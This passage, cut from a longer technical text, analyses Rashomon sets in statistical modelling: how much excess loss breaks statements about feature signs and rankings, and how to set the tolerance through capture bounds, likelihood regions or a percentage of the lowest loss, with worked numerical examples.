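The formula generalises a result from *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018), which developed "hacking intervals", the ranges of results that a researcher could obtain by making different permissible choices in an analysis. Some versions coincide with classical confidence intervals. In linear regression, aᵀA⁻¹a also determines the standard error of aᵀŵ, but this resemblance does not by itself give a particular tolerance a statistical guarantee.

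The range is exact only for squared loss. Dong and Rudin (2019) note in *Variable Importance Clouds* that the Rashomon set for logistic regression is convex but has no explicit formula, so they approximate it with an ellipsoid fitted to a sample of good models.

### When each statement breaks

The sign of aᵀw is the same in every good model until its range reaches zero. Setting |aᵀŵ| equal to √(t × aᵀA⁻¹a) and solving for t gives the breaking tolerance:

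t = (aᵀŵ)² / (aᵀA⁻¹a).

This last step is not in Laberge and colleagues' work, and neither is the term "breaking tolerance". The same algebra also gives the model at which the statement breaks:

w = ŵ − [aᵀŵ / (aᵀA⁻¹a)] A⁻¹a.

In the three-feature example, the results are as follows:

| Statement | aᵀŵ | aᵀA⁻¹a | Breaking tolerance | Attributions in the model where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
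| Feature 1 ranks above 2 | 0.2 | 20.00 | 0.002 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 |
| Feature 2 ranks above 3 | 0.5 | 6.26 | 0.040 | 1.38, 0.38, 0.38 |
| Feature 1 ranks above 3 | 0.7 | 6.26 | 0.078 | 0.41, 1.33, 0.41 |
| Feature 3 is positive | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.00 |
| Feature 2 is positive | 0.8 | 5.26 | 0.122 | 1.72, 0.00, 0.30 |
| Feature 1 is positive | 1.0 | 5.26 | 0.190 | 0.00, 1.70, 0.30 |
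| The gap is positive | 2.1 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 0.46, 0.26, −0.72 |

The models in the last column are borderline cases, with a tie or a value of zero. Any higher tolerance also admits models that reverse the statement.

For a sign, the breaking tolerance is the increase in loss when one removes the feature and refits the model. Without feature 1, the coefficient of feature 2 rises from 0.8 to 1.7 and makes up for most of what feature 1 contributed. Feature 3 has no substitute, so the breaking tolerance of its sign is almost half that of feature 1's, even though its attribution is less than a third as large. For a ranking, the breaking tolerance is the increase in loss when one forces the two attributions to be equal in size.

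The number of statements left at some common tolerances follows directly:

| Excess tolerance | Statements left | Lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | |
| 1% | 5 | 1 above 2 |
| 5% | 4 | 2 above 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 above 3, sign of 3 |
| 20% | 0 | signs of 1 and 2 |

At a tolerance of 1%, the good models already no longer all agree on which of the two most important features ranks higher. At 5%, the attribution of feature 1 ranges from 0.49 to 1.51 and that of feature 3 from 0.08 to 0.52. These ranges overlap, but feature 1 still ranks above feature 3 in every good model.

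Because the formula squares the margin, a very small excess loss is enough to overturn a small lead. If feature 1 led feature 2 by 0.4 instead of 0.2, with the same correlation, the ranking would hold for four times as much excess loss. It would still fail at 0.008, which is below a tolerance of 1%.

### How correlation changes the order of losses

The correlation between features 1 and 2 causes much of this fragility. The next table keeps the lowest loss and the attributions in the best model the same and changes only the correlation. It lists the excess tolerance at which each statement disappears from the explanation:

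| Statement | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 ranks above 2 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Feature 2 ranks above 3 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Feature 1 ranks above 3 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| Feature 3 is positive | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Feature 2 is positive | 0.640 | 0.122 | 0.013 |
| Feature 1 is positive | 1.000 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| The gap is positive | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.20 |

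At a tolerance of 5%, five statements survive with no correlation, four with a correlation of 0.9, and one with a correlation of 0.99. The sign of the gap, however, becomes more robust as the correlation rises. When features 1 and 2 nearly always move together, the data determine their joint effect well but barely constrain how to divide it between them, so grouping correlated features can help.

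The zero-correlation column also shows why signs are checked before rankings. By the formula, feature 2 would rank above feature 3 up to an excess of 0.125, and feature 1 would rank above feature 3 up to 0.245. But at 0.090, feature 3 no longer moves the prediction in the same direction in every good model, so the explanation drops feature 3 and both rankings. A ranking therefore disappears as soon as the order of the two features, or the sign of either one, is no longer the same in every good model.

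In a linear model, the distance from the mean cancels out of the formula, so the breaking tolerance of a sign is the same for every case except one exactly at the mean, where the attribution is zero. With curved effects, the breaking tolerance can differ from case to case. In their draft, Laberge and colleagues used the same additive models and tolerance to explain the predicted prices of two houses. For the cheapest house, which had no garage, the best model gave garage area a negative attribution, but other good models disagreed about the sign, so the explanation left the feature out. For the third most expensive house, which had a very large garage, all good models gave garage area a positive attribution.

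### The share of surviving statements

To follow the losses with a single number, Laberge and colleagues divide the number of surviving statements by the number possible. A prediction with d features has d signs and d(d − 1)/2 pairs to rank, so the share is

surviving statements / [d(d + 1)/2],

and it is zero if the good models disagree about the sign of the gap. In the three-feature example, where the denominator is 6, the share falls from 100% to 83%, 67%, 33% and finally 0%. The draft averages this number over all the predictions and calls the result utility, while the 2024 version calculates it separately for each prediction.

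The share gives every statement the same weight, so losing the order of two nearly equal features counts as much as losing the sign of the most important one. Rankings also far outnumber signs when there are many features. With 20 features, there are 190 pairwise rankings and only 20 signs, so an explanation could keep every sign and still have a share below 10%.

The share can drop sharply because it is set to zero when the gap is in dispute. Another case in the same regression, with a correlation of 0.9, lies 0.2 above the mean on features 1 and 3 and 0.2 below it on feature 2. Its attributions are 0.20, −0.16 and 0.06, so the gap is only 0.10. All six statements about the features break at the same tolerances as before, but the sign of the gap now breaks at 0.012 instead of 2.15, and the share falls from 83% to zero at that tolerance.

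This rule is strict. At a tolerance of 5%, all good models still agree that features 1 and 3 raise this prediction and that feature 2 lowers it. They disagree only about whether the prediction is above or below average. The rule suits someone who wants to know why the prediction is high or low, but someone who only wants to know the direction of each effect loses these three statements.

Conversely, in the original case, none of the six statements remains at a tolerance of 20%, but every good model still predicts an outcome well above average, with a gap between 1.46 and 2.74. No feature has a positive attribution in all of these models. The attribution ranges from −0.03 to 2.03 for feature 1, from −0.23 to 1.83 for feature 2, and from −0.15 to 0.75 for feature 3. An analyst can still report that the prediction is high, but not which features make it high.

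### Why one contradicting model is enough

Laberge and colleagues give two reasons for dropping a statement even when 999 of 1,000 good models agree on it. One is that majorities can produce circular rankings. Suppose that three models rank three features in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three models place feature 1 above feature 2, two place 2 above 3, and two place 3 above 1. Removing such cycles makes it hard to tell why a diagram includes some arrows and not others.

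Their other reason is that the analyst chose the tolerance to define which models are good, and the dissenting model meets that standard. If it is worse than the other 999, a slightly lower tolerance will exclude it. An analyst who wants to ignore the dissenting model should therefore reconsider the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance won't always help, because the dissenting model may be one of the best, as in the four-network example.

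In linear regression, one can calculate what share of the Rashomon set contradicts a statement. Feature 1 no longer ranks above feature 2 in every model once the excess reaches 0.002, but at 0.0025 the opposite order holds in only 0.8% of the ellipsoid's volume. This share rises to 19% at an excess of 0.01 and 35% at 0.05. It can never reach half, because the ellipsoid is symmetric around the loss minimiser. As long as each coefficient keeps the same sign throughout the set, a simple majority by volume would therefore give the same ranking as the best model, and the analyst would learn nothing from the other models.

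Requiring 90% agreement would avoid that problem, but the breaking tolerance would then depend on the number of features. The ranking would hold up to an excess of about 0.0054. In a regression with 20 features and the same values of aᵀŵ and aᵀA⁻¹a, it would hold up to about 0.026, because a smaller part of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies far from the centre in any one direction. Under full consensus, the breaking tolerance would be 0.002 in both regressions.

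Under full consensus, two features can be unranked even when their importance is far from equal. Laberge and colleagues suggest in their draft that one could read two unranked features as equally important and use background knowledge to decide between them. This is reasonable for features 1 and 2, which have close attributions and can easily replace each other. But at a tolerance of 10%, features 1 and 3 are also unranked, although feature 1 has more than three times the attribution in the best model and ranks higher in about 99% of the set by volume. Reporting the breaking tolerances of 0.002 and 0.078 alongside the diagram would let a reader distinguish the two cases.

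## Setting the tolerance so that the best model is included

A breaking tolerance shows how much excess loss can be allowed before a statement fails, but the analyst still has to decide how much to allow. One option is to set the tolerance just high enough that the Rashomon set probably contains the best-in-class model, which has the lowest expected loss on the whole population. The loss minimiser is only an estimate of this model. Because the minimiser also fits random variation in the sample, its loss on that sample is usually slightly lower than the best-in-class model's, and the tolerance has to allow for this difference.

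### What a capture bound guarantees

Write h* for the best-in-class model and L(h*) for its loss on the sample. In the 2024 version, Laberge uses the term capture bound for a tolerance ε that satisfies

P(L(h*) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of failure, such as 5%. The probability refers to repeated samples of the same size: in at least 95% of them, the Rashomon set would contain h*. Whenever it does, every statement on which the set agrees is also true of h*, because h* is one of the models that agree. The analyst learns something about the best model without knowing which one it is.

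The 5% risk applies to the explanation as a whole, because if h* is in the set, all the reported statements hold for it, including those about other predictions explained with the same set.

Any tolerance above a capture bound is also a capture bound, so the guarantee that the best model is included does not determine which tolerance to use. Laberge recommends the smallest capture bound. If h* is unique, a model with a higher loss than this bound is probably not the best, and requiring statements to hold for it too would only shorten the explanation.

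The guarantee does not cover how well h* describes the world. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to the artificial data with four features, where the outcome depends on cosines of x1 and x2. Because a cosine has the same value at x and −x, neither feature has any linear association with the outcome, so the best linear model gives both a coefficient of 0. It gives x3 a coefficient of 1.5. At the point where all features equal π/2, any Rashomon set that contains this model must leave x1 and x2 out of the explanation, even though they are the two most important features, each contributing 4.54 to the true outcome compared with 2.36 for x3.

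One can at least test whether a class is good enough to compete with others. Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, look for every class that contains a model as good as the best in any class considered. In their simpler procedure, the analyst fits one model from each class on part of the data, compares their losses on the rest, and rejects a class if its model does significantly worse. This controls the error rate in large samples, provided that each fitted model approaches the best in its class as the data grow. A stricter version rejects a class only if the test rejects every model in it. This version can also give a guarantee for small samples, but it may take far more computation. In both versions, a class that isn't rejected may still be inadequate, because there may be too little data to detect the difference.

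### Testing a short list of models

When the class is a short list (up to about 100 models, according to Laberge), the analyst can test each model directly. Kissel and Mentch (2024), in *Forward stability and model path selection*, describe this approach, called model set selection, as a series of hypothesis tests. For each model, the null hypothesis is that no other model on the list has a lower expected loss. The analyst keeps every model for which the data do not reject this hypothesis.

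Laberge compares each model h with the one that has the lowest loss, ĥ, in a paired t-test. For every example, one computes the difference between their losses,

dᵢ = ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(ĥ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and divides the average difference by its standard error, which is s/√n if s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of examples. A large positive result means that h is significantly worse. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because an unusually noisy outcome raises both models' losses, and much of that noise cancels in the difference. The tolerance is then the highest loss among the models that remain.

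In the example with the neural networks, where this test kept four of the five, the tolerance is therefore an RMSE of 0.585.

The worst remaining network has 54% more squared error than the best, so it is hard to describe it as almost equally good. It remains only because the test failed to show that it was worse, and a larger test set might well have excluded it. A capture bound should keep such a network, because a model that the data cannot rule out might be the best one. But the tolerance then depends on how much data the analyst has as well as on how good the models are.

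The test's guarantee covers only the best of the five trained networks, which may be much worse than the best possible network with the same architecture. The test data must also be separate from the data used to train the candidates.

Choosing the comparison model after seeing the test results can make wrongly rejecting the best model more likely. The best of the five networks may do worse than another on the test data by chance. Any of the other four could come first, so with tests at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly rejecting the best network could in principle be as high as 20%. Testing at the 1.25% level would bring this limit back to 5%. Another solution is to choose the comparison network before looking at the test data. Cecil and Mentch's theorem covers this kind of comparison, with a single comparison model and held-out data, if the sample is large and a few extreme values don't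 dominate the differences in loss.

Converting the test's results into a single tolerance can also readmit a model that the test rejected. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.30 and is slightly worse than the best model on nearly every example, while another has a loss of 0.34 because of a few large errors. The test may reject the first and keep the second, but a tolerance high enough to include the second, 0.34, admits both. The set still contains the best model with the stated probability, but including the rejected model may remove statements unnecessarily. An analyst with a short list of models can avoid this by requiring consensus only among those that passed the test.

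Testing every model on a long list takes a lot of computation. Kissel and Mentch propose a faster search that builds models one feature at a time. At each step, it draws many subsamples and records which feature most improves the model in each one. It then keeps every feature that isn't chosen significantly less often than the others, so the search can branch into several models. The user can set the probability, such as 95%, that a step keeps the feature with the highest chance of being chosen. That probability applies only to the single step. The best combination of features may not begin with the features that look best at first, so, as Kissel and Mentch warn, there is no general guarantee that the final collection contains the best model.

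### Bounding the loss of the best model

For a class with infinitely many models, one can instead work out how high the loss of h* is likely to be. Laberge's second capture bound assumes that h* generated the data, apart from noise:

y = h*(x) + Δ,

where the noise Δ is independent from one example to the next and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The errors of h* are then exactly the noise, so with squared loss

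L(h*) = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ².

Dividing each Δᵢ by σ gives a standard normal variable, and the sum of N squared standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. The smallest capture bound is therefore

ε = σ² × q/N,

where q is the value that this distribution exceeds with probability δ. For N = 500 and δ = 5%, q is 553.1. If σ² is 1, the tolerance is 1.106.

The variance of the noise is unknown in practice, so an analyst has to estimate it from the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the loss minimiser's predictions. Laberge did this for the additive model of house prices, whose RMSE on the 1,460 training houses was 0.141. The residuals had a similar spread for low, medium and high predictions, which supported using a single noise distribution. But they had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so Laberge fitted a Student-t distribution, which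 makes extreme values more likely.

Laberge then ran a simulation, drawing 1,460 noise values from the fitted distribution, averaging their squares, and repeating this 200,000 times. The 95th percentile of the averages gave a tolerance of 0.1444 on the RMSE scale. In squared error, this is about 4.9% above the lowest loss. Laberge concluded that the set had about a 95% chance of containing the best additive model.

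There is reason to think the true probability is lower. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.141 would have given a tolerance of about 0.145. Noise with heavier tails but the same variance should give a higher tolerance, because the average of its squares varies more, yet Laberge's tolerance is lower. This is probably because the fitted Student-t distribution had a smaller variance than the residuals.

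The residuals probably also understate the noise, because the model fits some of it. In least squares, the training loss is on average about as far below the noise variance as the test loss is above it, so the midpoint of the two losses gives a rough estimate of the noise variance. The additive model's test RMSE was 0.150, and the midpoint corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.146, which is above the tolerance of 0.1444. The best additive model may therefore have fallen outside the set. This check is rough because the test error has sampling error of its own, but it shows how much the best model's inclusion depends on Laberge's assumption that the loss minimiser and h* make nearly the same predictions on the training data.

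The method fails for very flexible models. A neural network that fits its training data perfectly has residuals of zero, so the method would estimate the noise as zero.

### A bound for classification errors

Laberge's third capture bound avoids assumptions about the noise. It applies to the 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one, and it requires a reference model from the same class that the analyst chose without using the sample. The bound is

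P(L(h*) ≥ L(h_ref) + m) ≤ exp(−N m²/2),

where m is a margin above the reference model's loss. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

We can see why this works by subtracting the reference model's loss from that of h* on each example. The difference is 1 if only h* is wrong, −1 if only the reference is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is at most zero, because no model in the class has a lower expected loss than h*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent values in an interval of width 2 exceeds its expected value by at least m with probability at most exp(−N m²/2).

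With 9,768 examples and δ = 1%, the margin is 0.031. If the reference model misclassifies 15% of the examples, the tolerance is an error rate of about 18%. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.077. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. At δ = 5%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 60,000 examples.

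The conditions on the reference model are easy to violate. Using the loss minimiser from the same sample biases the comparison, because that model's loss is low partly from being fitted to the sample. At the extreme, a class that can memorise every label contains a model with no errors on the sample. If h* has an error rate of 15%, a margin of 3.1 percentage points above zero will exclude it. A reference from a different, more accurate class may also exclude h*, since h* may have a higher expected loss than the reference. A poor reference from the right class is safe, but it raises the tolerance.

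The bound is also cautious because it allows for the possibility that the two models disagree on every example. If they disagree on only 5% of them, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.005 for the same 9,768 examples, a sixth of the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. But the analyst doesn't know h*, so they can't easily justify any particular rate of disagreement in advance.

Fisher and colleagues had already proved a more general result, which covers any loss function as long as the losses of two models on the same example never differ by more than a known amount B. They consider all models whose expected loss is at most a above that of a reference model, and any numerical property of those models, such as the prediction for a particular person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the values of that property all lie within its range over the models whose loss on the sample is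 at most

L(h_ref) + a + 2B √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

For 0–1 loss, B is 1, and setting a to zero gives a margin of √(2 ln(2/δ)/N). This differs from Laberge's margin only in having 2/δ instead of 1/δ. The 2 is needed because a range has two ends, and the set must include the models at both. If there is only one best model to include, the factor of 2 disappears. With 9,768 examples and δ = 1%, removing it lowers the margin from 0.033 to 0.031.

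A positive value of a gives a stronger explanation, whose statements hold for all models that are nearly as good as the reference in the population. The risk then applies to each statement separately, because different models may be at the extremes for different statements. To keep the total risk for six statements at 5%, an analyst could divide δ by six, which raises the last term by about 22%.

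The result also assumes that one can calculate the property exactly for any model. This holds for SHAP attributions when the background is a fixed list of cases, but a feature's importance in the whole population has to be estimated from the sample. Fisher and colleagues add a further correction for the error in that estimate when they apply their method to importance measured by scrambling a variable's values.

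These bounds need no separate measure of how flexible the class is, because a more flexible class puts more models into the Rashomon set, which widens the ranges. But Fisher and colleagues found that the intervals these weak assumptions give for variable importance are impractically wide, and used them only to show that the ranges observed in a sample are sensible estimates. To account for sampling error in their analysis of COMPAS, they used the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data.

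### Using the likelihood

Stronger assumptions about the noise allow much lower tolerances. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* defines a tethered hacking interval as the range of a result, such as a regression coefficient, over the Rashomon set of all models with a loss of at most θ. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood (the probability or probability density that a model assigns to the observed outcomes), a suitable θ makes this range a profile likelihood interval, a standard kind of confidence interval.

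To compute the profile likelihood of a coefficient, the analyst fixes the coefficient at each possible value, refits all the others, and records the best likelihood. A 95% interval contains the values whose profile log-likelihood is at most 3.84/2 below the maximum. Here 3.84 is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, which has one degree of freedom because the interval is for one coefficient.

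With normal noise of known variance, the condition on the likelihood becomes a limit on the total squared error:

Σ(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² ≤ lowest total + 3.84σ².

Dividing by N gives an excess tolerance of 3.84σ²/N for the average loss. If σ² is unknown and the regression has k coefficients, Coker, Rudin and King show that the usual 95% confidence interval for a coefficient is the coefficient's range over a Rashomon set with a relative tolerance of t²/(N − k), where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with N − k degrees of freedom. For 500 examples and four coefficients, this tolerance is 0.78%.

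Fisher and colleagues give the threshold as 3.84/(2N) because they measure loss by the negative log-likelihood. With normal noise, this loss contains the squared error divided by 2σ², so the same threshold on the squared-error scale is 3.84σ²/N, without the factor of two in the denominator.

Coker, Rudin and King also suggest finding the smallest loss at which a coefficient could be zero. In a linear model, this loss is the breaking tolerance of the coefficient's sign, expressed as a total loss. Multiplying a breaking tolerance by N/σ² gives the square of the test statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. In the three-feature regression with 500 examples and a noise variance of 1, the squared statistic is 1.0 for the ranking of feature 1 above feature 2, far below 3.84. It is 20 for the next weakest statement, that feature 2 ranks above feature 3.

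A tolerance of 3.84σ²/N gives 95% coverage for one statement at a time, such as the value of a single coefficient, but not for the whole model. If a linear regression with k coefficients is correct and the noise is normal, the excess loss of h* is σ²/N times a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. For four coefficients, that variable is below 3.84 in only 57% of samples, so h* lies outside the set in the other 43%. The reported range for any single coefficient still contains its value in h* in 95% of all samples.

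Capturing h* itself requires a joint region for all the coefficients, with an excess tolerance of σ²/N times the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. For four coefficients, this percentile is 9.49. The lower tolerance is enough for checking one statement, but the joint region is better for a complete diagram of signs and rankings, because each additional statement adds a chance of error.

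### Comparing the bounds on one example

The three-feature regression shows how much the choice of bound matters. Suppose there are 500 examples, the noise variance is about 1 and δ is 5%. Suppose also that the analyst estimates an intercept, which makes four parameters. Because all the features have mean 0, the intercept doesn't affect any of the breaking tolerances. The following comparison does not come from any of the cited works:

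| Basis for the tolerance | Excess tolerance | Statements left out of 6 | Examples needed to rank feature 1 above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues' bound, with errors up to 12 | 17.5 | 0 | 38 billion |
| Chi-squared bound on the loss of h* | 0.11 | 2 | 1.4 million |
| Joint likelihood region | 0.019 | 5 | 4,700 |
| Likelihood test of one statement | 0.008 | 5 | 1,900 |

The first row assumes that outcomes and predictions lie between −6 and 6, about three standard deviations of the outcome on either side of its mean. Squared errors can then be as large as 144, which is the value of B. The resulting tolerance is useless because even a model that always predicts zero, with a loss of about 4.2, would count as good.

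The chi-squared bound keeps only the positive signs of features 1 and 2. It is also sensitive to δ, since three statements remain at δ = 10% and one at δ = 1%. The joint likelihood region loses only the ranking of feature 1 above feature 2 and keeps the other five statements even at 99.9% confidence. Leaving the intercept out of the parameter count, which is reasonable because attributions do not depend on it, would lower the joint tolerance from 0.019 to 0.016 without changing the explanation.

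The last column assumes that the estimates stay the same as the sample grows. The ranking of feature 1 above feature 2 stops holding at an excess of 0.002, so the tolerance must be below that for the ranking to hold. The two likelihood tolerances shrink in proportion to 1/N, while the other two shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

The chi-squared bound and the joint region both aim to capture the same model with the same probability and assume the same normal noise. They differ because the first limits the loss of h*, whereas the second limits how much that loss exceeds the lowest one. One can split the loss of h* into these two parts:

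L(h*) = lowest loss + excess loss of h*.

In this example, the lowest loss varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.063, mainly because some samples are noisier than others. The excess averages only 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.006. A noisy sample raises every model's loss, so the increase gives little information about which model is best. The chi-squared bound still allows for such samples, even though the analyst can see from the lowest loss how noisy their own sample appears to be.

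If the analyst knows the noise variance and fixes the tolerance at 1.106, the lowest loss exceeds the tolerance in about 3.8% of samples. The Rashomon set is then empty, so it contains no model that could contradict a statement. These samples make up roughly three quarters of the 5% in which the bound fails.

If the analyst estimates the variance from the residuals instead, the tolerance rises and falls with the lowest loss. The set is never empty, but the bound becomes far stricter than intended. The excess tolerance is about 0.11, although 0.019 would be enough to include h* in 95% of samples. The chance of missing h* is less than one in a billion, so the analyst gives up three statements for more certainty than they wanted. This holds only when there are few coefficients relative to the number of examples. In a more flexible model, the excess loss of h* can be large enough to use up the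 whole margin, as may have happened with the house prices.

The chi-squared approach has one advantage if the model class is wrong. Its basic idea requires only the distribution of h*'s errors, whether they come from noise or from effects that the class cannot represent, so one could replace the normal distribution with another, as Laberge did for the houses. The likelihood tolerances rely more heavily on the model being right. If the true relationship is curved or the noise is larger for some cases than for others, the excess loss of h* no longer follows the chi-squared distribution described above, and the actual probability of including h* can be higher or lower than the nominal 95%.

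For an ordinary regression with many more examples than coefficients and residuals that look like normal noise, the joint likelihood region is the most useful of these capture bounds. For a short list of trained models, paired tests on held-out data are more suitable. Capture bounds are harder to set for penalised models. In kernel ridge regression, the tolerance applies to the error plus a roughness penalty, whose size is unknown for h*. When Laberge analysed COMPAS scores with such models, a capture bound would have required an unverifiable assumption about the smoothness of h*. Laberge instead set the tolerance at 1% above the lowest penalised loss, without a statistical guarantee.

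## Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest loss

When an analyst cannot justify any capture bound, Laberge recommends a rule of thumb in the 2024 version:

ε = (1 + r) × lowest loss,

where r is the relative tolerance. Laberge gives 5% as the typical value, adding that smaller ones are possible and that the rule carries no statistical guarantee. In the three-feature regression, where the lowest loss is 1, the rule sets the tolerance at 1.05, and four of the six statements remain. For the house prices it would set the limit on the RMSE at 0.1445, almost the same as the capture bound of 0.1444. This agreement is a coincidence, because the capture bound depends on the number of examples and the percentage does not.

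### Where the 5% comes from

Laberge cites two papers for the 5% tolerance, and both use it mainly in examples. *Variable Importance Clouds* defines the Rashomon set with the same formula. In its diagrams of regressions with two features, the outermost of several nested curves marks the 5% tolerance, and Dong and Rudin give no reason there for choosing that number.

The other paper, *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, applies 5% to support vector machines. In an artificial example, every model within 5% of the lowest loss assigns a new point to the same class, although the point's scaled distance from the boundary between the classes ranges from about 0.4 to 1.6. Coker, Rudin and King use 5% again when they predict which defendants will reoffend. In a passage on linear regression, where the example is 10%, they suggest choosing a percentage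 by deciding how much additional error one would accept, then finding out how far the estimate could move within that limit. This explains why one might use a percentage, but the analyst still has to choose the number.

For the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour method, Coker, Rudin and King suggest taking the range that a field's articles used over the last five years. By that standard, wide use would be a reason to choose 5%. But a convention only helps if people mean the same thing by it. Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024), in *Rashomon Effect in Educational Research*, also set ε to 0.05, but they add 0.05 to the lowest loss instead of adding 5% of that loss. They compared 424 tree-based models that predict Open University students' results from six demographic variables. If their loss is the share of wrong predictions, adding 0.05 gives a relative tolerance of roughly 37% for a course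 where good models were wrong 13.5% of the time. It gives about 12% for another course, where the models had to distinguish three outcomes and were wrong 43% of the time. Between 232 and 384 of the 424 models qualified, depending on the course and the number of outcomes.

### How the meaning of 5% depends on the sample size

Even with an agreed formula, 5% is a mild requirement on a small data set and a severe one on a large data set. For least squares, one can express the requirement as a t-statistic. Take a regression with N examples and p coefficients, including the intercept. A statement about the sign of aᵀw survives if its breaking tolerance is more than r times the lowest loss. The usual estimate of the noise variance is the lowest loss times N/(N − p), so the squared t-statistic is

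(N − p) × breaking tolerance / lowest loss.

The statement therefore survives exactly when

|t-statistic| > √((N − p) × r).

This is a rearrangement of Coker, Rudin and King's formula linking confidence intervals to Rashomon sets, but neither the condition in this form nor the following figures come from their paper:

| N − p | t-statistic needed at a tolerance of 5% | Relative tolerance equivalent to a 95% confidence interval |
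|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 0.39% |
| 10,000 | 22.4 | 0.038% |

The 5% rule is only slightly stricter than an ordinary significance test when there are 100 more examples than coefficients, but when the difference is 1,000, it drops statements that would have a p-value of one in a billion.

In the three-feature regression with 500 examples and four coefficients, the analyst keeps a ranking only if its t-statistic exceeds 4.98. The ranking of feature 2 above feature 3 has a t-statistic of 4.45, so the analyst drops it, although a result this strong would occur only about once in 100,000 samples if the two coefficients were equal. The analyst also drops the ranking of feature 1 above feature 2, which has a t-statistic of 1.0.

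More data would not restore the ranking of feature 2 above feature 3. If the estimates stayed the same with 5,000 examples, its t-statistic would rise to 14.1, but the threshold would rise to 15.8. With 50 examples, the rule is too lenient by conventional standards. It would keep the ranking of feature 1 above feature 3 with a t-statistic of 1.90, although a 95% confidence interval for the difference would include zero.

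In a simulation by Coker, Rudin and King, a relative tolerance of 10% gave a much wider interval than an ordinary 95% confidence interval would. They generated 500 observations in which a treatment raised the outcome by 2, and estimated an effect of 2.16. With the 10% tolerance, the estimate could lie anywhere between 1.52 and 2.80. By their formula, the confidence interval would run from about 1.98 to 2.34. They designed their intervals to cover the different choices that reasonable researchers might make with the same data, while a confidence interval accounts for random variation between samples.

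A fixed percentage is better understood as a minimum effect size. In least squares with a tolerance of 5%, all models in the Rashomon set give a feature's coefficient the same sign if removing the feature and refitting raises the squared error by more than 5%. Statisticians call this proportional increase Cohen's f², and a common convention in psychology treats 0.02 as a small effect and 0.15 as a medium one. A 5% tolerance therefore leaves out small effects, however certain they are. This makes sense for finding which features a model needs to predict well. A likelihood-based tolerance is better for testing whether an effect exists.

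The rule is also too loose when the features predict little. If the best linear model explains less than 4.8% of the variance in the outcome, a 5% tolerance on squared error admits a model that predicts the average for everyone. That model gives every feature an attribution of zero, so no statement about the features holds for every model in the set. Yet in a sample of 100,000, a regression that explains 4% of the variance can be overwhelming evidence that some feature matters.

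A percentage does not remove the effect of sampling error either. Coker, Rudin and King derive how much the ends of their intervals vary between samples. At a tolerance of 5%, the variance of each end is only about 2.5% larger than that of the estimate. A statement close to the limit can therefore survive in one sample and fail in another. If the coefficients in the three-feature example were exact for the population, the ranking of feature 2 above feature 3 would still survive in about three of every ten samples of 500.

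### When the extra loss is too small to matter

One can also defend a tolerance by arguing that nobody using the predictions would care about the extra error it allows. If two models' errors differ by so little, it is hard to call one model good and the other bad. In their draft, Laberge and colleagues argue, for example, that an extra error of 200 dollars in predicted house prices is negligible when the houses cost between 50,000 and 500,000 dollars.

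This argument requires the analyst to choose an acceptable increase in error first and then convert it into a percentage. If the best model has an RMSE of 20,000 dollars, an extra 200 dollars is 1% of the RMSE and about 2% of the squared error. If the best model has an RMSE of 40,000 dollars, the same 200 dollars is 1% of the squared error. Starting from 5% can allow a very different increase. The additive model in the 2024 version predicts the logarithm of the price, and its RMSE of 0.141 corresponds to an error of about 15.1% of the price. A relative tolerance of 5% on the squared error raises this to 15.5%, which is about 800 dollars more on a house worth 200,000. A buyer might not care, but a company that trades thousands of houses probably would.

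Dong and Rudin use a version of the argument when they recommend switching to a model that ignores race or gender if the Rashomon set contains one. They call the loss of accuracy "arguably negligible" because the new model is still in the set. This is reasonable if someone has already shown that the tolerance is harmless, but it cannot justify the tolerance, because the tolerance determines which models are in the set.

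The data may also distinguish models whose difference in loss is negligible in practice. Dong and Rudin illustrate trading accuracy for other goals with a survey about coupons for coffee shops, an example that reappears in the supplement to *Exploring the cloud of variable importance*. One variable records whether the respondent had no urgent place to go. The survey only asked people to imagine their situation, so an analyst might distrust this variable and prefer a model that relies on it less. Scrambling the variable multiplies the loss of the best logistic regression by 1.10, and that of the good model that relies on it least by 1.06. The second model's total loss is 2,366, about 3% more than the best model's 2,296.

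For logistic regression, the total loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the second model's log-likelihood is 70 lower. A joint 95% region for the eight coefficients would allow a drop of only about 7.8. If the survey answers are independent, the data are decisive evidence against the second model. An analyst who distrusts the variable and can accept slightly worse predictions may still have good reason to use the second model, but its membership in the Rashomon set is not evidence that it might be the best model.

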